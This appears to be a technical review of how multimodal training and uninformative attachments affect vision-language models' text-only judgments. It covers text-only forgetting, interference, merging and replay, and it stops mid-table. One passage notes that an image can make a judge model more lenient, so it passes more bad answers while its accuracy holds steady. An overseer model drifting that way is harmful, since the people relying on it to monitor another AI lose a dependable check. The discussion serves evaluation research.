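# When adding images or audio weakens a language model's judgment of text

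## How models are given images and audio, and three ways to measure the cost

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens so far. Most of the models that companies now release also accept images, and many accept audio. A language model that also accepts images is called a vision-language model, or VLM.

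The extra training a language model needs to handle images may make it worse at ordinary text questions, even when no picture is attached. A model may also answer a text question differently because someone attached a picture, even a plain white one. Both effects matter to anyone who uses such a model to grade, rate or screen text. They are easy to confuse because either one appears as a lower score.

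### From pixels to tokens

The usual VLM has three parts. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projector, usually a very small network, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then takes in the converted patches together with the text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reading the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings", where an embedding is the vector that stands for a token. In symbols, an image x becomes Z = P(E(x)), where E is the encoder and P is the projector, and the language model computes its answer from Z followed by the embedded question. The parts can differ greatly in size. In Lee and colleagues' main system, the encoder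 has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

A single image can take up hundreds of positions in the sequence. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) divide images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Doubling the image's height and width gives 1,024. In the audio encoder that the Qwen Team (2026) describe in *Qwen3.8-Omni*, one token covers about 160 milliseconds, so a minute of audio takes about 375 tokens. These counts depend on the size of the image or the length of the recording, not on the content, so a white square takes as many tokens as a photograph of the same dimensions, and a minute of silence takes as many as a minute of speech.

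Even empty tokens can affect how a model processes text. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, each layer updates a token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights sum to 1, so any weight on the image leaves less for the text. Training can push the weight on useless tokens close to zero, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

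Some recent models do without the encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that replaces a 550-million-parameter image encoder with a single matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, applied to raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels. The model takes in audio as 40-millisecond slices of the waveform, each made up of 640 numbers. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, also has no encoder, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). These models do all their visual processing inside the language model, in weights that also handle text, but the image still becomes a sequence of tokens alongside the words.

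### Adding images to a finished model, or starting with them

Most VLMs began as text-only models. The developer attaches an encoder to a finished language model (the base language model) and continues training on images paired with text, a process called multimodal tuning. Usually the encoder is already trained and the projector is trained from scratch for each new language model, as *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes.

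The developer then has to choose which weights to train. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector and kept the language model frozen. The model therefore cannot lose any skill on plain text, because without an image the system is just the original language model. It can still go wrong when an image is present. Most developers train more of the network. Qwen2.5-VL, a widely studied open model, started from the text model Qwen2.5, and its second training stage updated the encoder, the projector and the language model together, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026). When the language model's own weights change to fit image data, its older abilities can erode. In *WINGS*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) named the resulting drop on questions without images "text-only forgetting". Developers commonly guard against it by including plenty of plain text in the training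 data. In the main training stage of Qwen3.8-Omni, 1.1 trillion of the roughly 2.5 trillion tokens were text.

The alternative is joint pretraining, where a developer trains one model on text and images together from the start. This model has no earlier text-only stage whose skills it could lose. To find out whether it would have been better at text without the images, someone has to train a matching model on text alone.

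Researchers can match a multimodal model and its text-only twin on either the amount of text or the total computation. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, fix the text at 250 billion tokens and add image data on top, so the multimodal model gets more computation in total. Brown and colleagues fix the total computation instead, so their text-only model sees more text than the multimodal one. The first method tests whether images do damage when the amount of text is equal. The second tests whether images are worth the text they replace, and a model could pass one test and fail the other.

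The word "native" does not reliably distinguish the two approaches. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey by An, Lu and colleagues (2026), reserves it for models that integrate the modalities deeply, and includes Qwen2.5-VL, although that model was built from a text model. Wu and colleagues reserve it for models trained from scratch. The Qwen Team call Qwen3.8-Omni "natively multimodal" too, although its language model came from an earlier one, Qwen3.8-Next, which already had an image encoder. To measure how much adding images or audio weakens a model's judgment of text, it is more useful to know whether a text-only ancestor exists and whether anyone can still run it.

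### Judgments that need only text

A language-only judgment is one that requires only the text. Solving a mathematics word problem is one example, and rating words is another. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models how concrete a word is, or how easily it evokes a mental picture. Deciding whether to refuse a request also counts if the request never mentions an image, because attaching a picture doesn't change how harmful the request is. Grading answers counts too. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 compare other models' answers with reference answers, using only the text of each.

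You can check whether a question belongs in this group by removing its image. When Lee and colleagues did this with MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images, their system's score fell from 56.8% to 42.3%. Those questions need their images, so they can't be used to test whether an unneeded image does harm.

Word ratings are harder to interpret, because a photograph of a dog could plausibly be evidence about how easily "dog" brings an image to mind. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can change how a reader understands the question. They argue that the rating concerns the word in general, not any particular picture, and they tried the same manipulation on human raters as a check. That seems reasonable, but a shift in ratings is still harder to call an error than a wrong sum is.

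### Three comparisons

Nearly all of the evidence comes from one of three designs.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base model against its multimodal version, both on text alone | The weights | The questions, with nothing attached | Text-only forgetting |
| 2. One multimodal model, with and without an uninformative image or recording | The presence of extra tokens | The weights and the question text | Interference |
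| 3. One multimodal model, given the same content as text, as an image, or as both | The form in which the content arrives | The weights and the information | Trouble reading the image, or trouble using what it contains |

Comparison 1 looks the simplest but is the hardest to interpret causally. Jiang and colleagues use Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL because the second was developed from the first, which makes them about as closely matched as public models get. Still, all the later training differs, including Qwen2.5-VL's training on video and a separate round of instruction tuning. Brown and colleagues note that published models vary in data, architecture and computation all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. A drop from the base model to the VLM is real for anyone who has to use the VLM, but attributing it to the images requires a controlled training run.

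Comparison 2 is much better controlled because the model stays the same, but it doesn't show which property of the attachment caused the effect. An attached picture, for example, makes the prompt longer and may also suggest that the question is about the picture. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, therefore added a condition with neutral filler text in place of the image, and Jiang and colleagues added random noise and mismatched photographs. *When Silence Matters* (2025) applies the design to sound by adding silence or noise to text reasoning questions.

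In comparison 3, the image contains the question itself, typically as black text on a white canvas, so a wrong answer may only mean that the model misread a digit. To separate reading from reasoning, Sun and colleagues included a two-step condition in which the model first transcribes the image and then solves the problem from its own transcript. Another approach is to supply the question as both text and image, so that the model still has the full question even if it can't read the image. Sun and colleagues did not run that condition.

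### A worked example

Suppose a test of 1,000 text questions. A base language model answers 80% correctly. Its multimodal version answers 76% with text alone, and 73% when a white image accompanies every question. (The numbers are invented.)

The drop from 80 to 76 is comparison 1, and those 4 points are forgetting. The drop from 76 to 73 is comparison 2, and those 3 points are interference. Someone who tested only the base model without images and the VLM with them would find a 7-point loss but couldn't tell how much came from each cause. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An operator can recover the 3 points lost to interference by removing attachments the task doesn't need. The 4 points lost to forgetting come from changes to the weights, so cleaning up the input may not recover them.

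The base model in the example can't accept images, so we can't measure how the white image's 256 useless tokens would affect its performance. The nearest substitute is to give it filler text.

The 3-point drop is also a net figure. The white image might have spoiled 30 answers and repaired none, or spoiled 100 and repaired 70. The influence rate, the share of items whose correctness flips in either direction, is 3% in the first case and 17% in the second, and a user would notice the second far more. The standard error of the drop is about 0.5 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so the drop is much less certain in the second. Some flips happen with no image involved. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that repeated runs were not bit-identical even with random sampling switched off, so a study that reports flips should run the text-only condition twice and report how many occur between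 those two runs.

### What accuracy leaves out

All the scores in the example measure accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy can stay the same while other aspects of a model's judgment get worse.

Measuring confidence calibration can reveal a cost that accuracy misses. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends only on which option gets the highest probability, so an attached image could raise the top option's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 on every question without changing accuracy. Anyone who sends low-confidence answers to a human for review would then have none to send, even though just as many answers would be wrong.

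Ratings have no right answer in this sense, so researchers measure agreement with human ratings instead. Jiang and colleagues use root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the model's rating of each word and the average human rating. They call closeness on this measure "calibration" too, although the measure doesn't involve confidence. If people rate four words 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the model has the order right but an error of 0.5. That error doesn't matter for ranking the words, but a rule that acts on every word rated above 3 would catch two words instead of one.

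The same thing can happen to a judge, meaning a model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of other models. Suppose a judge sees 50 good answers and 50 bad ones, and accepts 40 of the good and 10 of the bad. It is right 80 times out of 100. If an attached image makes it a little more lenient, it might accept 45 good answers and 15 bad ones. Its accuracy is still 80%, because it is right about 45 good answers and 35 bad ones, but it now accepts 50% more bad answers. This matters if the judge is an overseer, a judge whose verdicts people use to supervise or monitor another AI system, because an overseer is meant to stop bad answers.

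## Text skills before and after multimodal tuning

Vision-language models (VLMs) score higher than their base language models on some text-only tests and lower on others. Early VLMs got worse at arithmetic word problems and better at some questions about everyday life. Other skills improved or declined depending on the base model and how researchers scored the answers. Some recent models lose only a little, but their developers also train them on so much extra text that it is hard to tell how much the image training alone would weaken them.

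### Early results

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who coined the term "text-only forgetting", ran one of the more controlled comparisons. They attached one of two standard image encoders (CLIP or SigLIP) to two base models, Vicuna-1.5 and Qwen1.5, trained the resulting VLMs on the same image data, and then ran 16 text tests. Here are the results of six of those tests, in percent correct, for the SigLIP versions.

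| Text test | Vicuna | Vicuna VLM | Qwen1.5 | Qwen1.5 VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 51.2 | 50.6 | 60.9 | 51.2 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 58.7 | 52.7 | 71.0 | 57.7 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 25.2 | 23.1 | 56.8 | 51.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 13.8 | 10.8 | 37.5 | 33.2 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 42.4 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 51.7 |
| CHID (Chinese idioms) | 39.1 | 53.5 | 71.9 | 74.3 |

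Qwen1.5 fell on 12 of the 16 tests and lost 3.4 points on average. Vicuna fell on 11 but lost only 0.4 points on average, mostly because of its 14-point gain on Chinese idioms. Without that test, its average loss would be 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the tuning data, which added variety in language, including Chinese, and sometimes resembled the test questions. So even here, where every VLM was trained on the same data, some of the change came from the text that accompanied the images.

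Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, studied three released models from the LLaVA family, a widely copied open design. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 started from Vicuna, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral started from Mistral, a stronger base model. The team extracted the language model from each VLM and tested it in the same way as the original Vicuna or Mistral model.

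| Text test | Mistral | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 66.0 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 57.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.8 | 72.2 | 59.9 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.7 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.3 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
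| RACE-High | 46.1 | 44.6 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 35.6 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K | 39.5 | 32.8 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 16.8 |

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored lower on seven of the eight tests after multimodal tuning. The Vicuna-based models held steady or improved on every test except GSM8K and HellaSwag, and the drop on HellaSwag was less than a point. All three VLMs got worse at GSM8K and better at CommonsenseQA.

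The CommonsenseQA gain suggests that a model might learn things from pictures that it can use in text. To check, Ratzlaff and colleagues sampled 60 questions that a VLM got right and its base model got wrong, such as one asking where cars usually travel at very high speeds. They judged that a picture could convey the relevant knowledge for 60% of them. That fits the idea, but it's weak evidence without knowing the share among all CommonsenseQA questions. If that share is also 60%, the sample gives no sign that the gains came from pictures.

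Later studies differ on how much visual training affects text skills. *A failure of Imagination* tested closely matched pairs of text-only and vision-trained models on a shape-counting task that is much easier to do from a picture. Given the text version, both kinds of model did about equally badly, so the visual training hadn't helped. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) removed a direction in the models' internal activations that relates vision to language, and found that multimodal models rely on visual-spatial structure even for text-only spatial problems. Multimodal training can either create this structure or strengthen what the base model already had. The paper also cites earlier work in which VLMs beat their base models at spatial reasoning in text, so multimodal tuning does not always weaken text skills. These results are compatible,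 since a model can use a visual representation without getting more answers right on a particular task.

### Do stronger models forget more?

Mistral beats Vicuna on all eight tests but lost more text skill in multimodal tuning, so Ratzlaff and colleagues concluded that stronger language models degrade more. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two base models. Zhang and colleagues' results point the same way, since Qwen1.5 is stronger than Vicuna and also lost more. But Vicuna is the weaker model in both studies, so the pattern could be specific to Vicuna.

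One possible explanation is that Vicuna had less text skill to lose. It scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing, on OCNLI, a three-option test in Zhang and colleagues' set. Vicuna may also have gained more from LLaVA's training, which is partly a second round of instruction tuning and would help a model more if its earlier instruction tuning was weaker.

The size of the effect also depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the base model's score. On GSM8K, the one test where every model lost several points, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral lost 6.7 points and the Vicuna models lost 3.3 and 3.4, but the proportional losses were similar, at 17%, 16% and 17%. All three models also fell on HellaSwag, where LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, the stronger model, did lose proportionally more, at about 10% compared with less than 1% for the Vicuna models.

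Another result points in the opposite direction. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained three existing VLMs on a series of new image tasks and tracked their average score on eight other benchmarks. When the team updated the whole language model, LLaVA-NeXT, which started lowest at 59.9, lost the most, 35.9 points. LLaVA-OneVision lost 23.3 points from 76.4, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 24.6 from 77.9. The benchmarks involve images, so this result doesn't settle the question for text, but it makes a general law less plausible. A fair test would give identical image training to several base models of different strength from one family.

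### The same two models, different answers

The two early studies got opposite results when comparing LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues' version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 5.5 points below Vicuna on RACE-High, 3.8 below on OpenBookQA and 4.0 below on ARC-Easy. Ratzlaff and colleagues found LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.2, 3.0 and 0.7 points above Vicuna on the same tests.

The likely reason is a difference in scoring. Vicuna alone got 77.1% on OpenBookQA in one study and 33.0% in the other, so the two teams must have posed the questions very differently. Ratzlaff and colleagues used a standard evaluation program that, for multiple-choice tests, compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. A team can instead let the model write an answer and extract the choice from it, but then a correct answer may be marked wrong because it is phrased oddly. Multimodal tuning changes how models phrase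 things, so the scoring method alone could turn a small gain into a loss.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports a third comparison of LLaVA and Vicuna. On a mix of MMLU and ARC questions, LLaVA was less accurate and its confidence was less well calibrated. The paper attributes this to the VLM having adapted to inputs that include an image. It proposes a module that predicts internal vectors from the text and inserts them where the image would have been.

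### Reinforcement learning on images

Newer VLMs also go through reinforcement learning, which the early LLaVA models lacked. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that earned above-average reward more likely. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL this way on about 47,000 image questions, then tested it on text alone. Because Qwen2.5-VL is already a VLM, the comparison measures the effect of further image training, not the full change from the base language model.

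The study compared two reward schemes. The simpler one, Vision-R1, rewards correct answers. In Vision-SR1, the model first describes the image in words, then reasons and answers. The same model then receives only the question and its own description, and gets a second reward if it can still answer correctly. This second step gives the model practice at reasoning from text.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
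|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.3 | 15.1 | 78.5 | 65.2 |
| 3B after Vision-R1 | 47.7 | 23.1 | 82.2 | 66.0 |
| 3B after Vision-SR1 | 48.1 | 23.2 | 83.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.4 | 17.1 | 86.0 | 73.4 |
| 7B after Vision-R1 | 53.4 | 26.7 | 85.5 | 68.2 |
| 7B after Vision-SR1 | 56.1 | 26.3 | 87.6 | 70.8 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, SuperGPQA covers graduate-level subjects, and MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems. The smaller model improved on all three. The larger one improved greatly on the two knowledge tests but got worse at MATH-500 under both schemes.

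I would not take either result for the 7B model at face value, but for different reasons.

Before the training, the 7B model scored lower on MMLU-Pro than the 3B model, which is strange for two models from the same family. Most likely, it often failed to put correct answers in the expected format. The training rewarded a fixed answer format, so much of the 20-point rise probably came from better formatting. The fall on MATH-500 could be partly chance. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 5.2 points is suggestive, but a gap of 2.6 is well within the noise.

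*Staying VIGILant* (2026) reports that further visual training changed a VLM's MMLU and GSM8K scores by less than 0.2 points, while runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Some visual training therefore causes no measurable loss on these tests, and a reported change of a few tenths of a point could easily be random variation between training runs.

### Choosing the right sibling

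The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) has the fullest recent set of text scores for a VLM and its text-only relatives. Its tables list the flagship VLM, with 235 billion parameters, beside an updated text-only Qwen3 labeled 2507. The version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly scores lower than the text-only model on 12 of 17 text tests, and 0.8 points lower on average across all 17. The version that reasons at length before answering scores lower on 19 of 22. Its largest drops include 6.5 points on HMMT, a mathematics competition, and 4.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The report says the flagship "surpasses its text-only counterpart on the majority of language benchmarks", but these results don't support that claim for the 2507 model.

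These changes are mostly losses, though small ones for a model that has also learned to process images. The direct-answering version gained 4.4 points on AIME-25, another mathematics competition.

Qwen published scores for two text-only counterparts of a smaller model, the original Qwen3 and the 2507 update. The table shows a few of these scores for the 30-billion-parameter versions that answer directly.

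| Text test | Original Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 | 21.6 | 69.3 | 61.3 |
| GPQA | 54.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 24.8 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| MultiIF (instructions in several languages) | 70.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |

The VLM scores higher than the original Qwen3 on 16 of 17 tests. Compared with the 2507 update, it scores lower on 11, higher on 5 and the same on 1. The VLM gained 48 points over the original at competition mathematics, but the text-only update gained 40, so better training after pretraining explains most of the improvement. Similarly, the VLM's 10-point deficit on Arena-Hard may reflect a difference in chat training rather than damage from images.

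*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing the effect of further training without images. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two related models, Qwen2.5-VL and a text-only version that Qwen's developers trained further to handle very long inputs. On four tests that are sensitive to answer format, the text-only version lost much less than Qwen2.5-VL, so additional training alone isn't enough to explain the loss. Because the two related models differ in more than images, the paper also trains a matched pair from a shared base model, one on image-text data and one on text. This matched comparison is the one to copy when trying to establish that images cause the loss.

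### Attention shift and added modules

Zhang and colleagues trace forgetting to a change in where the model directs its attention. Suppose an image sits in the middle of a prompt, with text before and after it. In layer l, let a(i, j, l) be the attention weight that token i gives to token j. For any group of tokens S, such as the text before the image, they add up the attention the group receives:

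A(S, l) = the sum of a(i, j, l) over every token i in the prompt and every token j in S.

They compute this for each layer and call the resulting curve the layer-level attention weights of S. They then take the Pearson correlation ρ between the curves for the text before and after the image, and define the attention shift as 1 − ρ, averaged over prompts. The shift is 0 if attention to both stretches of text rises and falls together through the layers, 1 if the two curves are uncorrelated, and 2 if they move in opposite directions.

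Across more than 100 VLMs trained for the study, a larger shift in attention went with a larger drop in scores on text-only tests. The shift occurs only when the prompt contains an image, so it cannot directly cause the drop. At most, it is a symptom of some change in the weights that also affects plain text. Overly aggressive training might produce both the shift and the drop.

Their remedy, Wings, adds two small attention modules to every layer, one for visual tokens and one for text:

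1. The developer trains the projector and the visual modules on image-text pairs. The visual modules take over some of the work of attending to the image.
2. The developer then adds the text modules and trains the language model itself, in small steps.
3. In each layer, a small network called a router looks at the attention weights and decides how much of each module's output to add to the layer's normal output.

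The added modules output zero at the start, so they cannot disrupt the model before they have learned anything.

With Qwen1.5 as the base, Wings brought MMLU back from 51.2 to 60.5, almost the original 60.9, and RACE-High from 57.7 to 69.6. Its average over the 16 tests was about half a point above the base model's. On GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, it recovered only 0.7 of the 5.4 points lost, and ARC-Easy fell further with the Wings modules than without them.

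Wings works for many skills, but this doesn't confirm the explanation, because Wings also adds capacity and trains the language model at a low learning rate, in addition to redirecting attention. Zhang and colleagues found in their tests that a lower learning rate alone preserves text skills, though the model then does somewhat worse on questions about images.

*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* offers another explanation based on attention, and this one could apply to plain text. Language models tend to put a lot of attention on one or a few tokens, often the first, regardless of their content. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The paper links the loss of text ability to image training that disturbs the sink, and proposes measuring the sink's strength in the base model before that training as a warning of how much text ability the model could lose.

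### Weight drift and merging

A more basic explanation is that training on images moves the weights away from values that worked well for text. Freezing the language model, as Lee and colleagues did, prevents any loss on plain text. LoRA is a less strict method that lets the weights change but restricts each change to a weight matrix to a simple form with few adjustable numbers. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 with CLIP, it lost an average of 3.6 points over the 16 text tests with ordinary training and 1.1 with LoRA. But the VLM trained with LoRA was worse with images, scoring 69.1 instead of 74.3 on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions. LoRA also didn't always protect text skills, as the Vicuna version scored lower on MMLU with LoRA than without it.

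If drift is the problem, moving the weights part of the way back should help. Ratzlaff and colleagues tried this with model merging, which needs no further training. Call the base model's weights B and the VLM's language-model weights V. The procedure is:

1. Subtract V from B, weight by weight.
2. Keep the largest differences and set the rest to zero, on the theory that the largest ones matter most for language.
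3. Multiply what remains by a number α between 0 and 1, and add it to V.
4. Reattach the image encoder.

The merged model is M = V + α · trim(B − V). Without trimming, this becomes M = (1 − α)V + αB, a weighted average that equals the VLM at α = 0 and the base model at α = 1.

The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction to V − B, which would push the model further from its base. If a weight is 0.30 in the base model and 0.50 in the VLM, with α = 0.1, the printed formula gives 0.52 and the corrected one gives 0.48. The error seems to be only in the write-up. The appendix describes the VLM as the starting point and the language model as the model merged into it, which implies B − V, and the scores approach the base model's as α grows. Here are some of the scores for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, where GQA and MMBench are tests with images.

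| α | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the VLM) | 59.7 | 32.8 | 55.1 | 40.6 |
| 0.05 | 61.6 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| 0.5 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.95 | 66.0 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Base model | 66.0 | 39.5 | – | – |

Moving the tuned model slightly back toward the base model recovers most of the lost text skill, but moving it a long way back destroys its vision. At α = 0.1, its GSM8K score was higher than the base model's, although the 3.6-point difference is less than two standard errors. Its RACE-High score didn't recover at all at that setting. The Vicuna-based models regained only about 30% of what they had lost on GSM8K.

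The most informative row is α = 0.05, where moving the selected weights 5% of the way back to the base model recovered the whole GSM8K loss and raised MMBench by 26 points. Such a small step probably couldn't have restored the model's arithmetic if image training had erased it. The MMBench gain can't have come from the base model, which has no visual skill. It seems more likely that the VLM had these abilities all along and something was interfering with its answers.

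### A change in answering style

Zhu and colleagues have the best evidence for that idea. They trained LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in photographs and reading clocks. The model's scores on the eight broader benchmarks dropped sharply after the counting task. The scores mostly recovered after the medical task, even though the medical data contained nothing designed to reteach the lost skills.

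Their explanation is that training on counting had made the model prone to answering with numbers. One version, for example, captioned a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". To measure this tendency, they had the model caption 100 images at successive points in training. At each word they recorded the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens, and they averaged these probabilities. The higher the average, the worse the model did on the broader benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

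Both quantities change during training, so the correlation alone wouldn't prove much. But Zhu and colleagues also intervened by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before each task and adding a penalty whenever the new model's next-token probabilities departed from the copy's. The model still learned to count, and its broader scores held up.

They got a similar result by choosing which weights to train. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The last matrix in the feed-forward part adds its result to the information the model uses to predict the next word. The figures below are averages over three orderings of the five tasks.

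| Part of the language model trained | Gain on each new task | Change on the eight broader benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward part | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward part, last matrix frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention part | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing that one matrix in each layer removed most of the forgetting and barely reduced learning. Training still updated about 3.8 billion weights, two thirds of the feed-forward part, so how much of the network changes is a poor guide to how much the model forgets. The effect of the change on the output seems to matter more.

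All eight benchmarks involve images, so applying this to text-only forgetting takes some inference. Several text results fit: the 7B model scored below its 3B counterpart until it learned the answer format, the losses were concentrated in format-sensitive tests, and performance recovered after a 5% merge. GSM8K fits less well. Ratzlaff and colleagues put eight worked examples before every GSM8K question, which should have shown the model how to answer, but the VLMs still lost about a sixth of their score. Either the examples can't override the habit, or the models lost some arithmetic skill.

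### Replaying text

Developers most often counter forgetting by continuing to train on text. In text replay, they mix text-only examples in with the image examples, so a change to the weights that helps with images but harms text raises the training loss. They don't need to know why forgetting happens, but they have to find the data and pay for the extra computation.

Qwen used plain text at several stages of training Qwen3-VL. It first trained only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, on 67 billion tokens. It then trained the whole system on about 2.1 trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, raising the share of plain text partway through. In the instruction tuning that followed, a third of the 1.2 million examples were text-only, as were about half of the examples in the long-reasoning data. Qwen also trained its smaller models to match the output probabilities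 of stronger ones, using only text.

Qwen also changed how much each example counts. Weighting every example equally makes a long document count no more than a short caption, while weighting every token equally can make the document far outweigh the caption. Qwen chose a compromise based on the square root of the number of tokens, and reports that it improved performance on images without harming text. The report's ablations, in which Qwen varied one component at a time, cover the image encoder and its connection to the language model. They don't include a run with less text, so they can't show how much of the result is due to replay.

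Replaying examples from earlier tasks may not be the most efficient remedy either. Zhu and colleagues tried it and found that penalising changes in the output worked better, although this was again on tasks with images.

Much of the text in a recipe like Qwen's is new to the model or comes with guidance from a stronger model. This text can teach skills the base model lacked, so a 5-point gain from better text data would hide a 3-point loss from the images. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train the base model on the same additional text without images and compare the result with the VLM.

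## Models trained on text and images together from the start

Much of the loss of text skill during multimodal tuning may be avoidable. When researchers train one model from scratch on text and another on the same text plus images, the two end up about equally good at text. However, a developer who used the computation for images to train on more text instead would get a slightly better text model.

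### The same text, with and without images

Wu and colleagues trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sizes and four amounts of image data. Every model got the same 250 billion text tokens, plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and web documents with pictures. The ratio r of multimodal tokens to text tokens runs from 0 to 0.3. The models use a single layer, rather than an image encoder, to turn each patch of pixels into a vector. They learn to predict only text, so the images serve only as context for the words around them.

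All 24 are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, a small router sends each token to 8 of 128 parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, so each token uses only a fraction of the weights. The sizes below include only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. The scores are percentages averaged over 16 text-only tests.

| Ratio r | 71M | 128M | 340M | 590M | 874M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
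| 0 (text only) | 22.8 | 25.0 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 37.3 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 30.6 | 34.0 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| 0.2 | 22.8 | 24.7 | 30.6 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 45.2 |
| 0.3 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 30.2 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 46.0 |

Adding images has no consistent effect. At the largest size, all three multimodal models score 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than the text-only model. At 874 million parameters, the model with the most image data scores 0.6 points lower than the text-only one.

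The smallest models are weak evidence because they have hardly any skill to lose. At 71 million parameters, every model scores between 25% and 28% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU on which random guessing scores 25%. Even the largest model is small by current standards, and 250 billion tokens of text is far less than the 45 trillion tokens of mixed data used to train Inkling.

Wu and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, and scores on single tests fluctuate during training. The largest text-only model's score on SpatialEval, a set of spatial puzzles described in words, fell from 40.3% to 36.0% between 225 and 250 billion tokens of training. A one-point gap between two averages could therefore be due to chance.

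The multimodal models also trained for longer than the text-only model and on more text, since their extra tokens include the captions and other text around the images. Either difference could have made up for some harm from the images.

### What the images cost

A comparison that holds the text fixed does not account for the computation used in the extra training. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated how much total computation a multimodal model needs to reach the same text loss as a text-only model. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next.

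They count the computation spent on text as C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of text tokens, and 6 is the usual estimate of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with ratio r spends a further rC on multimodal data, for a total of (1 + r)C. They then fit the lowest text loss that any of their model sizes reached at each budget with this curve:

L = E + (K / C)^β

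E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and β sets how fast the loss falls towards it. The fit uses the same E and β for every mixture, and only K varies. A mixture with a lower K reaches any given loss with proportionally less text computation. Wu and colleagues therefore compare mixtures by a single ratio, Γ, which is a mixture's K divided by the K for text alone.

| Ratio r | Γ | Total computation to match text-only loss, (1 + r)Γ | Total if the developer keeps all the text and adds images |
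|---|---|---|---|
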